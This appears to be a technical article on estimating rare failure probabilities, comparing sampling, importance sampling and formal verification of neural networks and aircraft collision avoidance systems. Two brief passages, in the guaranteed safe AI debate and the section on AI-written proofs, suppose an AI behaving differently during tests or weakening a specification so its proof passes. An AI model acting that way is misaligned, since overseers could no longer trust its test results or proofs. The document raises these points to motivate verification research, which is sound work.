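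u = 10⁻⁵ + (1 − 0.1 − 10⁻⁵)u,

which gives u ≈ 10⁻⁴. Direct sampling would need about a million runs to estimate this with a 10% relative error. If the backup were 10,000 times more reliable, u would be about 10⁻⁸ and direct sampling would need ten billion runs, but the equation would be just as easy to solve.

A real model needs one equation for each state, and the number of states grows exponentially with the number of components. Ten components with ten conditions each have ten billion combined states. The result is also only as accurate as the probabilities in the model, such as the 10⁻⁵ for the backup.

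*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2025) uses branch and bound to compute bounds on a probability, such as the probability p of failure. The algorithm starts with the bounds 0 ≤ p ≤ 1 and divides the input space into boxes. If it proves that a box contains no failures, it subtracts the probability of that box from the upper bound. If it proves that every input in a box fails, it adds the box's probability to the lower bound. It splits the undecided boxes further, starting with the most probable.

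For the braking system, a proof that errors between −3.5 and 3.5 are safe gives p ≤ 4.65 × 10⁻⁴. A proof that all errors above 4.1 or below −3.7 cause a crash gives p ≥ 1.28 × 10⁻⁴. Once the undecided strips around the two thresholds are 0.02 wide, p must lie between 1.83 × 10⁻⁴ and 1.98 × 10⁻⁴. These bounds are certain if the model is right. The upper bound also has to include the rear-end collisions that sampling from N(4,1) missed, because every part of the input space counts towards it until a proof shows that part is safe.

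Boetius and colleagues tested the method on networks from an aircraft collision avoidance system. On 125 problems with two varying inputs, it took 21 seconds on average, compared with 33 minutes for an earlier tool on faster hardware. Problems with five varying inputs were much harder. For one network, the true share of violating inputs was 0.15%, which another tool took over 12 hours to calculate exactly. The new method's bounds were 0% to 3.31% after ten seconds, 0% to 1.55% after a minute, and 0.08% to 0.29% after an hour.

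On the three networks with these figures reported, increasing the time from one minute to one hour narrowed the gap by a factor of only 2.6 to 7.4. The remaining gaps were all at least 0.2 percentage points, far too wide to check a target of 10⁻⁶. In a separate test on census data, the method solved problems with up to seven inputs in less than 30 minutes each but did not finish within an hour with eight. Direct sampling does not need more runs as the number of inputs grows.

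### How far neural network verifiers get

The annual neural network verification competition shows the current limits of formal proof. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part that year. In 2026 there were 13 tools, and the main track had 3,373 problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 94% of them, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The table shows its results on some of the benchmarks.

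| What the network does | Problems | Proved | Counterexample found | Not solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifies sentences | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Keeps a simulated drone stable | 80 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Classifies images (138 million parameters) | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Classifies images into 100 classes | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Classifies images (vision transformers, under 80,000 parameters) | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
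| Classifies images (trained to make proofs easier) | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| Recognises traffic signs | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The proposers chose many of these problems because they were hard, so the share left unsolved isn't typical of ordinary use. Methods have still improved considerably. Tran and Xiang mention an early one that could only handle networks with at most 20 hidden neurons.

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The winner proved all 18 properties of the network with 138 million parameters but left 77 problems unsolved for vision transformers with less than a thousandth as many. Difficulty seems to depend more on how many inputs vary, how far they vary, and how tightly the verifier can bound each operation. Some of the 18 properties, for example, concern changes to a single pixel.

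Among networks of the same type, larger ones can be much harder to verify. On one of the classifiers trained to make proofs easier, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 6.6% of 10,000 problems, with 1,000 seconds allowed for each. On a wider version of that network, it ran out of time on 14.3%. But in another pair, trained to withstand larger changes to the image, about 1.3% of problems timed out on both the narrower and the wider network.

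Many proofs also cover very small regions. In one benchmark, the best tools solved 99 of 100 problems about an indoor camera, but the camera moved by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre. A driverless car would need proofs for far larger changes and for a sequence of decisions.

### When the verifier is wrong

Verifiers are complicated programs, and a bug can make a method that is sound in theory give a false proof. In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer, three tools gave 58, 94 and 955, and the other four gave between 1 and 14 each. Most of these answers are probably less serious than the counts suggest. The tool with 955 was an early version with a bug that corrupted its counterexamples, and an engineer who replays a bad counterexample will see that it doesn't produce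 a failure. A false proof is more dangerous because it has no counterexample to replay.

The competition can't reliably detect false proofs either. For most problems nobody knows the correct answer, so the organisers accept a claimed proof unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. They credited the tool SobolBox with 204 proofs, although its developer describes such results as "high-confidence but unsound". SobolBox tests many inputs and searches for the network's extreme outputs, so these results are a form of sampling. Another tool, ACT, received credit for proving all 200 vision transformer properties, while the winner proved only 123. ACT's proofs may all be valid, but the scoring doesn't establish that, and ACT gave ten incorrect or unsupported answers on other benchmarks.

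Rounding causes further disagreement. Many verifiers reason about exact numbers, while the network computes with rounded ones, so an input very close to the boundary can fail in one calculation and pass in the other. In a benchmark of 50 adaptive cruise control problems, the winner got credit for 34 proofs and the runner-up for 17 counterexamples. These add up to 51, so at least one problem counted as both proved and violated. This was presumably a borderline case, because the rules give full points to a counterexample that fails only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, without penalising tools that claim a proof.

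Ladner and colleagues suggest, as a longer-term goal, that verification tools produce proofs another program can check. The checker can be much simpler than the verifier, so less can go wrong. Until tools do this, it is sensible to run two independently written verifiers on an important claim, though both could contain the same mistake.

### The debate over guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes applying formal verification to advanced AI systems in general. In this proposal, a world model describes how the AI system's actions affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces an auditable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The proof could show only that the probability of harm is below a limit, rather than that no failure can occur.

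The case for this approach is strongest where testing works poorly. If a single failure could be catastrophic, developers can't deploy the system and count failures to find out how safe it is. A capable AI system might also behave differently during tests, or create situations that the testers never thought of. A proof over all behaviours in the world model would cover these cases, provided the model includes them.

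Critics doubt that such a world model is possible. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs are about symbols, and so give no strong guarantee about the physical world. Proving that an AI system's output can't help cause a pandemic, for example, would require a very detailed model of human biology and measurements of the starting conditions. Dickson also doubted that AI would make verification much easier in time to help.

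Supporters can reply that a world model need not be exact. As with reachability, the model only has to include everything that can happen, even if it also includes things that can't. This answers part of the objection, but a loose model can produce "unknown" for a safe system, as it did in the lane-keeping example. The looser the world model, the fewer useful systems a verifier can prove safe. The proposal therefore looks most promising for narrow tasks with well-understood physics, and much less promising for a general assistant that talks to people.

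The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has since funded Safeguarded AI, a research programme that Dalrymple designed, with £59 million. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark argued that developers need not deploy powerful neural networks directly. A neural network could instead help to write an ordinary program that people can verify and use in its place. This avoids having to verify the network, but it works only for tasks that an ordinary program can do well. Nobody knows how to specify precisely how to recognise a pedestrian in a camera image, for instance.

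### What AI changes about writing proofs

Dickson now looks too pessimistic about AI's ability to help with the labour of proving. Formal proofs used to take so much work that few projects could undertake them. By 2009, proving the correctness of seL4, an operating system kernel with about 8,700 lines of C code, had taken about 20 person-years. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) also describes the "enormous human effort" that such proofs have required, then reports what happened when its author let an AI coding agent try.

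Tegmark reported that AI systems succeeded on 27% of tasks in the proof language Lean, 44% in Rust and 82% in Dafny. Dafny finds many proof steps automatically, which probably explains part of the difference. He expected the rates to rise quickly, and newer models do write much longer machine-checked proofs. An engineer doesn't have to trust the AI that wrote a proof, because a separate program checks every step and rejects the proof if any is invalid.

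AI can also write verifiers. Two researchers built Vibecheck, the runner-up in the 2026 competition, over two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It solved 3,108 problems in the main track, only 56 fewer than the winner, and gave no incorrect answers there. But an AI-written verifier requires more trust than an AI-written proof. When Vibecheck reports "proved" without a proof that another program can check, the engineer has to rely on code that an AI wrote.

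Even when proofs take less work, engineers still have to write the model and the specification. In the lecture *From Vibe Coding to Vibe Proving*, Vojdani (2026) identifies the amount of work that modelling takes as the weakness of formal verification. Engineers can learn part of a model from data, but a learned model may predict things that are physically impossible. *Safe Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Dynamics and Control* (Drgoňa, Nghiem and colleagues, 2025) describes ways to prevent this. For example, a neural network can predict only another vehicle's steering and acceleration, and the equations of motion then give its path. The predicted path is always physically possible, but the vehicle may take a different one.

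An AI that writes the program, the proof and the specification can make the proof easier by weakening the specification. A contributor to a Lean community discussion argued that humans should "own" the specification and take responsibility for it.

An honest mistake in the specification can be just as serious. Suppose the engineer specifies only that the braking car must not hit the car ahead. An AI could then prove that every sensor error below 4 is safe, and the proof checker would accept it. She would conclude that p is at most 3.17 × 10⁻⁵, but the true value is six times as high because her specification omits the vehicle behind.

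## Both methods applied to aircraft collision avoidance

Aircraft collision avoidance is a good case for comparing sampling with formal verification, because researchers have applied both to the same family of systems for years. The FAA developed this family, ACAS X (Airborne Collision Avoidance System X), to replace TCAS, the system that large airliners carry today. ACAS Xa tells airline pilots to climb or descend. ACAS Xu is for unmanned aircraft and also advises turns.

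*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes these systems as the last layer of protection, after flight planning and air traffic control. The systems mostly act in the final minute before a possible collision. Researchers usually measure failure by counting near mid-air collisions (NMACs), in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. Fewer than one NMAC in ten is an actual collision.

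### How the decision tables work

TCAS follows rules its designers wrote by hand. ACAS X uses a large table that gives a score for each advisory in each situation, and it issues the advisory with the best score. For climb and descend advisories, the table defines a situation by the difference in height between the two aircraft, their vertical speeds, the previous advisory, and the time until they are close together horizontally.

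Engineers compute the costs by dynamic programming, working backwards from the moment of a possible collision. They set a large penalty for a collision and smaller ones for issuing or reversing an advisory. The cost of an advisory is its own penalty plus the average cost of the situations it may lead to a moment later. They calculate the average from a probability model of how the other aircraft may accelerate and how long the pilot may take to respond.

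For example, suppose the penalty is 10,000 for a collision and 1 for an advisory. If the chance of a collision is 0.001 without an advisory and 0.0001 with a climb advisory, the expected penalty is 10 without the advisory and 2 in total with it, so the system tells the pilot to climb. If both chances are ten times smaller, the expected penalties are 1 and 1.1, so the system gives no advisory. The complete system therefore has a failure probability above zero by design, because ACAS X accepts a small risk of collision to avoid needless alerts, which distract pilots and weaken their trust.

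The table needs an entry for every combination of these quantities, so it grows quickly. The table for ACAS Xu's turn advisories takes up over 2 GB, which is too large for older aircraft computers, according to *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020). Researchers therefore trained 45 neural networks to reproduce it in less than 3 MB. Each network covers one combination of the previous advisory (five options) and the time until the aircraft reach the same height (nine values). Each network has 300 neurons in six layers, and its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds.

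These networks belong to an early prototype. The ACAS Xa system that regulators approved for airliners uses tables.

### Sampling realistic encounters

To estimate how often ACAS X fails, researchers needed a nominal distribution of aircraft encounters. They extracted encounters from nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States and used them to fit two Bayesian networks, which are probability models that represent how variables depend on each other. One generates the starting positions and speeds, and the other generates the changes in motion at each time step. Together they form an encounter model, from which a simulator can draw any number of encounters. If there is too little data on a new type of aircraft, modellers have to rely on expert judgement.

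Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, give results from MIT Lincoln Laboratory for three sets of simulated encounters:

| Encounter set | Encounters | NMAC probability with TCAS | NMAC probability with ACAS X | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLCEM | 5.96 million | 2.18 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.74 × 10⁻⁴ | 20% |
| SAVAL | 75.2 million | 4.36 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.63 × 10⁻⁴ | 17% |
| SA01 | 100,000 | 4.11 × 10⁻² | 1.87 × 10⁻² | 54% |

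The LLCEM failure probabilities are close to the braking system's, and direct sampling estimates them well. Assuming every encounter carried equal weight, ACAS X had about 1,040 NMACs in the LLCEM set and TCAS had about 1,300. The relative error of each estimate is then about 3%, and the difference between them is more than five standard errors. The choice of encounter set affects the estimates far more than sampling error does, since ACAS X's failure probability is about 100 times as high in SA01 as in LLCEM.

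Simulation also measured the alert rate, which has to be low for pilots to accept the system. In another set of 293,101 encounters, TCAS alerted 252,656 times and ACAS X 121,267 times, counting each aircraft separately.

For much rarer failures, researchers have used importance sampling and chosen the proposal distribution with the cross-entropy method, as Katz and colleagues describe. In the aircraft test by Delecki and colleagues, importance sampling reduced the number of runs needed by a factor of about 18.

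### Searching for the most likely failures

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely sequence of events leading to a failure. Lee and colleagues applied it to prototypes of ACAS Xa, which they had only as compiled programs. A reinforcement-learning algorithm influenced how the simulated pilots flew by choosing the simulator's random seed at each step, for up to 50 steps. It received a reward for causing a near mid-air collision (NMAC), a penalty based on the miss distance if it caused none, and a further penalty for unlikely manoeuvres.

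The algorithm found a near mid-air collision (NMAC) in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters, while direct sampling found none in the same computing time. The 18% is not a failure rate, and the starting positions were already likely to lead to an NMAC.

The way the failures happened was more informative than their number. In several, the two aircraft crossed in height during the five seconds before a pilot responded to an advisory. A pilot told to climb was by then below the other aircraft, and so climbed towards it. In others, the pilot first manoeuvred against the advisory, or one aircraft suddenly accelerated towards the other as they were about to pass. Lee and colleagues thought these events were even rarer in practice than their model predicted, partly because the simulation left out the earlier traffic warnings that pilots receive.

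With three aircraft, the search found near mid-air collisions in 25 of 100 encounters. In some of these, all three aircraft received conflicting coordination messages and then instructions to follow the same climb rate, so they came closer without gaining vertical separation. The ACAS X developers already knew of this problem and were working on it.

Lee and colleagues also searched for encounters in which only one of the two systems failed. From 2,700 starting situations, they found 28 NMACs that occurred only with ACAS X and 39 that occurred only with TCAS. The 28 came from ten starting situations, so the counts are weak evidence about which system is safer. But the individual cases showed a weakness in ACAS X, the newer system. It waits longer before alerting, which prevents many unnecessary alerts but can leave too little time when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast.

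### Proofs about advisories

For the formal proof, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) modelled ACAS X as a hybrid system, which combines continuous motion with discrete events such as a new advisory. They worked out a safe region for each advisory, the situations in which following it is enough to prevent a collision. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) restates their theorem that the aircraft never collide if they start inside the safe region of the current advisory and the system issues each new advisory only inside that advisory's own safe region.

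A simple case shows what a safe region looks like. Two aircraft are flying level at the same height when one pilot receives an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute. The pilot responds after five seconds and accelerates upwards at a quarter of g. That pilot's aircraft gains 100 feet about 10.6 seconds after the advisory. The advisory is therefore safe if the two aircraft stay more than 500 feet apart horizontally until then.

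Jeannin and colleagues then compared the safe regions with the advisories from a real version of ACAS X and found situations in which the two conflicted. Such a counterexample deserves investigation but doesn't always mean that the aircraft would collide. The safe region described above includes only situations in which no further advisory is needed, but the real system can strengthen or reverse an advisory later.

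The proof also assumed that the other aircraft kept a constant velocity, which rules out many of the manoeuvres that adaptive stress testing found. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) relaxed this assumption by treating the encounter as a game between two pilots, whose actions can interfere even when both are trying to avoid a collision.

### Checking the ACAS Xu networks

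The neural networks raised a different problem, because a network can give a wrong advisory between the tested points. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced an early neural network verifier and used it to check ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks. One property was that if another aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the network advises a strong right turn.

Some properties applied to a single network and others to most of the 45. Reluplex produced 130 proofs and 36 counterexamples, and ran out of time on five checks. The finished checks took about ten days of computing, including 50 hours for a single proof. Of the counterexamples, 35 concerned one property and showed behaviour that the researchers later judged acceptable. The other confirmed a fault already found in simulation, where a network disagreed with the original table.

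Each finished check took almost an hour and a half on average. The 2026 verification competition set 186 problems on the same 45 networks, and Ladner and colleagues report that each tool had only 116 seconds per problem.

Even a proof of all ten properties would not show that the aircraft avoid each other, because each property concerns a single advisory and a collision depends on a series of advisories and on how the aircraft move between them.

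### Proofs that include the aircraft's motion

A closed-loop proof covers both the controller and the motion it causes. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) over-approximated the networks' advisories and the aircraft's motion, then checked whether the resulting set contained a near mid-air collision (NMAC). The paper applied the method to simplified systems built for research.

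Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, attempted a proof for the full operating range of the 45 networks. They made assumptions that favoured the system: perfect sensors, immediate responses, and another aircraft that flies straight at constant speed. Their method works backwards from collisions:

1. Divide all the collision states into small cells by position, speed and heading. The first attempt used 1,267,200 cells.
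2. For each cell, calculate exactly where the aircraft could have been one second earlier.
3. Round those earlier states to a grid, run the networks on them, and keep only the states in which the networks would have advised the turn that leads to the collision.
4. Repeat until no earlier states remain, which proves the cell safe, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet (11.5 miles) apart, which gives a complete path to a collision.
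5. Replay any such path on the original networks without rounding. If it doesn't end in a collision there, use a finer grid.

The search usually found a real collision in less than a minute. In one collision, the aircraft was already moving clear of a faster aircraft coming up from behind, and the networks turned it back into the other's path.

Bak and Tran then restricted the aircraft's own speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second (about 680 to 820 miles per hour). This time they completed a proof in 32 minutes, after checking 3.7 million cases. Few unmanned aircraft fly that fast, and the proof applies only to a controller that rounds its inputs to the grid before running the networks. They also checked for collisions only once per second. Two aircraft approaching head-on at a combined 2,000 feet per second would cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone in half a second, so they could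 collide between checks.

### What each method missed

Bak and Tran also compared their search with random simulation under the same ideal assumptions. They ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters for aircraft at the same height, and another 100 batches for aircraft whose vertical separation was shrinking.

| | Same height | Shrinking vertical separation |
|---|---|---|
| Average NMACs per 1.5 million random encounters | 17.07 | 0.07 |
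| Highest own speed in an NMAC found by random simulation | 452 ft/s | 343 ft/s |
| Highest own speed in an NMAC found by the backward search | 882 ft/s | 964 ft/s |

The backward search showed that aircraft flying faster than 500 feet per second weren't safe, though an engineer who relied on the random runs might have concluded that they were. But these simulations drew speeds and angles uniformly, without steering towards failures, so adaptive stress testing might have done much better. The rates in the table also don't describe real traffic, which isn't spread uniformly over the operating range.

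An earlier study simulated 1.5 million encounters with sensor noise and estimated an NMAC probability of about 10⁻⁴, but the estimate didn't show whether the noise or the controller caused the failures. In their formal analysis, Bak and Tran assumed perfect sensors and still found collisions, so the controller must be at fault in their cases.

Simulation studies often summarise safety as a risk ratio, the probability of an NMAC with the system divided by the probability without it. This ratio can hide NMACs that the system causes. Suppose 1,000 encounters would end in an NMAC without any system. One system prevents 980 of them and causes none, while another prevents 990 and causes ten. Both leave 20 NMACs and have a risk ratio of 0.02, but only the second endangers aircraft that would have been safe without it. A counterexample like the one with the faster aircraft behind reveals this difference.

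These proofs, however, could not have shown that ACAS X has 20% fewer NMACs than TCAS in realistic traffic, or half as many alerts, because those results depend on how often each kind of encounter occurs. The formal models described here included only two aircraft, so they did not cover the three-aircraft coordination problem.

### Choosing a method

The experience with ACAS X, together with the earlier examples, suggests the following comparison.

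| | Direct sampling | Importance sampling | Formal verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | A way to run the system under nominal conditions | The same, plus the nominal density and usually a measure of closeness to failure | A mathematical model of the system and its surroundings |
| Scale | Systems of any size, but the number of runs grows as 1/p | Large systems, but long runs with many random inputs are difficult | Small models or restricted conditions, however rare the failure |
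| Form of the answer | An estimate of p with a confidence bound | An estimate of p, usually with an approximate error | A proof, a counterexample or "unknown", and sometimes bounds on p |
| How it goes wrong | Too few failures, or the wrong nominal distribution | The proposal misses a way of failing | The model or specification omits something, or the verifier has a bug |
| Is the error visible? | Too few failures give a wide bound, but a wrong distribution doesn't show | Often not, because the estimate can look precise | "Unknown" is visible, but an omission isn't |

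An engineer who can complete about 100/p runs should normally use direct sampling, because its statistical error is the easiest to see. For ACAS X at p = 1.74 × 10⁻⁴, that is about 570,000 encounters. Importance sampling becomes worthwhile when p is much smaller or each run takes a lot of computation, preferably after a separate search for different kinds of failure. Formal verification is most useful for a component with a clear specification and few inputs, such as a single ACAS Xu network.

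### What the authorities accepted

Regulators approved ACAS Xa mainly on the basis of simulation and flight tests. Two standards bodies, RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, set the performance standards by consensus among regulators, manufacturers, pilots, controllers and others. Throughout development, the design team showed these bodies simulated safety and alert rates, and other experts often evaluated collision avoidance systems independently. Lee and colleagues reported their stress-testing results to the developers, who used them to improve the design and assess the remaining risk. RTCA accepted ACAS X as the successor to TCAS in September 2018.

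The developers used flight tests to check the simulator, hear from pilots and find faults. The two major tests included 279 scripted encounters, far too few to measure a failure probability near 10⁻⁴. Airline pilots then flew with the system for nine months in ordinary operations, which led to changes in its traffic warnings and in how it tracks other aircraft. Monitoring continues in service, using the report that the system broadcasts every time it tells a pilot to manoeuvre.

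Katz and colleagues include formal methods among the validation techniques that researchers have applied to these systems, but they do not list a proof among the steps to approval. International standards do recognise the risk ratio as a safety measure. It measures how much the system reduces a risk that other layers have already made small, which makes it a very different test from a target of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. Jet airliners now have about one mid-air collision per 650 million flight hours, or 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, with all the layers working. A last layer that fails in one or two encounters per 10,000 is compatible with that rate because dangerous encounters are rare.

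The approval covers systems that use tables. Katz and colleagues expect that certifying neural networks will require new regulatory processes, so the networks that compress the ACAS Xu table would need their own safety case.

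## Proving the common cases and sampling the rest

An engineer can prove that a system is safe in ordinary conditions and run the simulator only for the others. Formal verification works best on a restricted set of conditions, and direct sampling would otherwise use nearly all its runs on ordinary conditions, in which the system is safe anyway.

The verified region is the part of the space of conditions in which a proof excludes failure. The residual region contains the conditions that no proof covers. Its residual mass, w, is the probability of landing there under the nominal distribution. If a fraction r of the runs in the residual region fail, then

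p = (1 − w) × 0 + w × r = wr.

To estimate p, the engineer takes four steps:

1. Prove that no run in some region fails.
2. Calculate w from the nominal distribution.
3. Draw runs from the nominal distribution restricted to the residual region, and simulate them.
4. Multiply the share of these runs that fail by w.

The last step matters because the simulated runs come only from the unproved conditions, where failures are far more common than in ordinary use.

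### How much a proof saves

Suppose a prover shows that the braking system is safe for every sensor error between −3.5 and 3.9. The error falls outside this range with probability w = 2.81 × 10⁻⁴. The engineer simulates 47 errors from outside this range, and 32 of them cause a collision. She estimates the collision probability as 32/47 × 2.81 × 10⁻⁴ = 1.91 × 10⁻⁴, which matches the true value.

To find how many runs she needs in general, note that each run contributes w if it fails and 0 if it passes. The variance of one result is w²r(1 − r), which equals p(w − p) because p = wr. With n runs,

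relative error = √((w − p)/(np)).

Without a proof, w is 1 and this becomes the formula for direct sampling. The table gives the number of runs needed for a 10% relative error with proofs covering different ranges.

| Sensor errors covered by the proof | Residual mass w | Failure rate in the residual region | Simulated runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.019% | 524,000 |
| −2 to 2 | 0.0455 | 0.42% | 24,000 |
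| −3 to 3 | 0.0027 | 7.1% | 1,300 |
| −3.5 to 3.9 | 2.81 × 10⁻⁴ | 68% | 47 |

The proof for errors between −2 and 2 stays far from both thresholds but still removes 95% of the work. The proof in the last row comes within 0.1 of each threshold, and a prover may take much longer to get that close in a realistic model.

The engineer also needs a way to draw conditions from the residual region. For a single normal variable, she can draw from the two tails directly. In harder cases, she can draw from the whole nominal distribution and discard the draws that fall in the verified region. With w = 2.81 × 10⁻⁴, she keeps about one draw in 3,560. This is usually practical because generating a condition and checking whether a proof covers it takes much less computation than simulating a run.

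The braking engineer can save simulations even if she can't calculate w, the probability that the error falls outside the verified range. *Reliability analysis of discrete-state performance functions via adaptive sequential sampling* (2022) describes recording a pass, without running the simulator, for any condition already known to be safe. If she draws 524,000 errors and uses this method, she simulates only about 147 of them and gets exactly the result that simulating all of them would have given. If she knows w, she needs only 47 simulations because she no longer has to estimate it.

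### Certifying a target

The same split reduces the number of clean runs needed to show that p is below a target τ. If n runs from the residual region all pass, the engineer can say with 95% confidence that r is below about 3/n. Since p = wr, this means that p is below 3w/n. To bring that bound down to τ, she needs

n ≥ 3w/τ.

Ray and Thakkar derive this rule and apply it to a target of 10⁻⁹. With no proof, the engineer needs three billion clean runs. With w = 10⁻³ she needs three million, and with w = 10⁻⁶ she needs 3,000. If w is 10⁻⁹ or less, she needs none, because the system can't fail more often than it enters the residual region.

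The rule doesn't make a good system more likely to pass. Suppose the braking engineer wants to show that p is below 10⁻³ and has a proof for errors between −2 and 2. She needs about 137 runs without a failure instead of 2,995, but each is 22 times as likely to fail. Her chance of passing is 56% either way. As with direct sampling, she can raise it by planning a longer test that allows a few failures, and that test also needs far fewer runs than it would without the proof.

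Drawing from the residual region is a form of importance sampling in which every run has the weight w. The proposal never produces a run in the verified region, which would be a serious flaw if the proof had not shown that no failures exist there. Without such a proof, a certificate needs about 3/τ runs however good the proposal is, because a hidden failure region could always lie where the weights are about 1 or more. The proof ensures that no possible failure has a weight above w, so the finite-sample bound for weighted runs can shrink accordingly.

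If failures are still rare inside the residual region, the engineer can use importance sampling or splitting there. These methods can again miss a type of failure, such as the rear-end collisions, but the proof still guarantees that p is no greater than w.

### The argument for provable probabilistic safety

He and colleagues make the general case for this combination under the name "provable probabilistic safety". Their argument has five steps:

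1. Society accepts some risk from useful machines, so a developer only has to prove that p is below an acceptable threshold θ.
2. Proving that a driverless car or household robot never fails is impractical.
3. Testing alone isn't enough either, because road tests are expensive and dangerous and a simulator may understate the risk.
4. Proofs and sampling have different strengths. A proof can cover every scenario in a limited set, while sampling needs only a way to generate scenarios, which a developer can learn from data.
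5. The developer should therefore prove safety on the set that formal methods can handle and use statistics to bound the risk outside it.

They write the set of verified scenarios as Ω and state the goal in two parts:

f(x) = 0 for every x in Ω, and E[f(x)], taken over x outside Ω, is below θ.

The second part is ambiguous. If the expectation is the total nominal probability of failures outside Ω, it equals p, and the condition is correct. If it is the failure rate among runs drawn from outside Ω, it equals r, and the condition is much stricter than necessary. In the braking example with the widest proof, p is 1.91 × 10⁻⁴ but r is 0.68.

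The difference affects their main theorem, which adds the average of f over runs drawn outside Ω to several error terms and requires the total to be below θ. This average estimates r, so it should be multiplied by w. As printed, the condition is still sufficient for safety, but the braking system could not meet it for any θ below about 0.68. A larger verified region would make it harder to meet, because failures would make up a larger share of the remaining runs. The article's supplement includes the missing factor, written as 1/α, where it shows that the split reduces the sampling error.

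With the factor restored, the argument holds if developers can verify a large enough Ω. The fourth step assumes they can, and this is the argument's weakest point. He and colleagues suggest that Ω may cover most normal scenarios, but say it is hard to find and enlarge when scenarios have many variables. They propose describing scenarios with fewer, more meaningful variables, though this may exclude some unusual cases. The exclusion is harmless if those cases go into the residual region. But a developer might describe a junction only by its traffic density and the weather, and declare "light traffic, dry road" verified. If the proof ignored a cyclist hidden behind a parked van, the verified region would contain a failure, and nobody would sample there.

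He et al. present their proposal as a roadmap, and it is feasible only if someone can both prove the common cases and sample the rest on a real system.

### Earlier combinations

In *An Abstract Monte-Carlo Method for the Analysis of Probabilistic Programs*, Monniaux combined random testing with abstract interpretation, which proves facts about all of a program's possible behaviours at once. The method gives upper bounds on the probability of an outcome, such as a failure, in programs that have both random inputs and inputs whose probabilities are unknown. This suits a system that faces both random sensor faults and unpredictable people, since an engineer can sample the faults and assume the worst about the people.

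Bishop, Bloomfield and Cyra (2013), in *Combining Testing and Proof to Gain High Assurance in Software*, argued from a case study that combining the two methods can give more general results than testing alone, with less effort than a full analysis of the code. *ProbReach* (2014) describes a tool that computes verified probabilities that a physical system with random starting parameters will reach a given state. It also describes SReach, a related tool that combines statistical techniques with formal decision procedures and can handle large numbers of random variables.

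### How DiSE works

Ray and Thakkar built the split into DiSE, a tool that estimates how often a program violates its specification. It requires a program that always gives the same output for the same input, a finite set of integer inputs, and a known, independent probability distribution for each input.

One example in the DiSE paper is a small safety monitor with a single input x. If x is below 50, the monitor always reports "safe". If x is 50 or more, it may fail, depending on a condition too complicated for the solver to analyse. Only about one random input in 175 is 50 or more, so direct sampling wastes nearly all its runs on inputs below 50, while a purely formal method can't resolve the condition. DiSE proves the case below 50 with a single solver call and then samples only inputs of 50 or more.

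DiSE divides the inputs into regions as it goes. It starts with one region that contains every input and runs the program on a few random ones. Each run passes through branches in the code, such as "x < 50", and DiSE uses these conditions to split a region in two. It then uses an SMT solver to check whether every input in a new region follows the same path through the program and gets the same result. If the solver proves this, DiSE closes the region and stops sampling it.

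Every region that remains open contributes to one of two error terms. If DiSE has sampled region i, which has probability wᵢ, it has an interval for the failure rate there with half-width hᵢ. The statistical error adds up these uncertainties:

ε_stat = Σ wᵢhᵢ, over the sampled open regions.

If DiSE has neither sampled nor closed a region, the failure rate there could be anything from 0 to 1. The unresolved mass adds up the probabilities of these regions:

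W_open = Σ wᵢ, over the open regions with no samples.

Suppose the braking engineer has proved the range from −3.5 to 3.9. She has measured the failure rate below −3.5 to within 0.1 and hasn't yet sampled errors above 3.9. The lower tail has a probability of 2.33 × 10⁻⁴, so it adds 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ to the statistical error. The upper tail adds its whole probability, 4.8 × 10⁻⁵, to the unresolved mass. Her estimate of p is therefore within 7.1 × 10⁻⁵ of the truth, at the confidence level of the interval. Measuring the failure rate above 3.9 to within 0.1 as well would reduce this bound to 2.8 × 10⁻⁵.

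Ray and Thakkar prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate is within

ε_stat + W_open + β

of the true value, where β allows for errors in the calculated probabilities of the regions. The theorem has three conditions:

- The region probabilities add up to 1, and their total error is at most β.
- Every input in a closed region really does give the result that the solver proved.
- The interval for each sampled region is anytime-valid, so it holds however long DiSE continues sampling.

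The proof adds up the possible error from each region. A closed region contributes none, a sampled region at most wᵢhᵢ, and an unresolved region at most its probability. All the intervals have to hold at once, so DiSE sets a maximum number of regions in advance and divides δ among them. With δ = 5% and at most 100 regions, each interval has to hold with 99.95% confidence.

The theorem holds however DiSE chooses its next step, so a poor choice wastes time but can't invalidate the result. At each step, DiSE compares its options by their expected reduction in error per program run. For k more runs in a region, this is the region's probability times the expected narrowing of its interval, divided by k. For a split followed by a proof attempt, it is the region's probability times the chance that the solver closes one of the two halves, divided by the solver's time converted into program runs.

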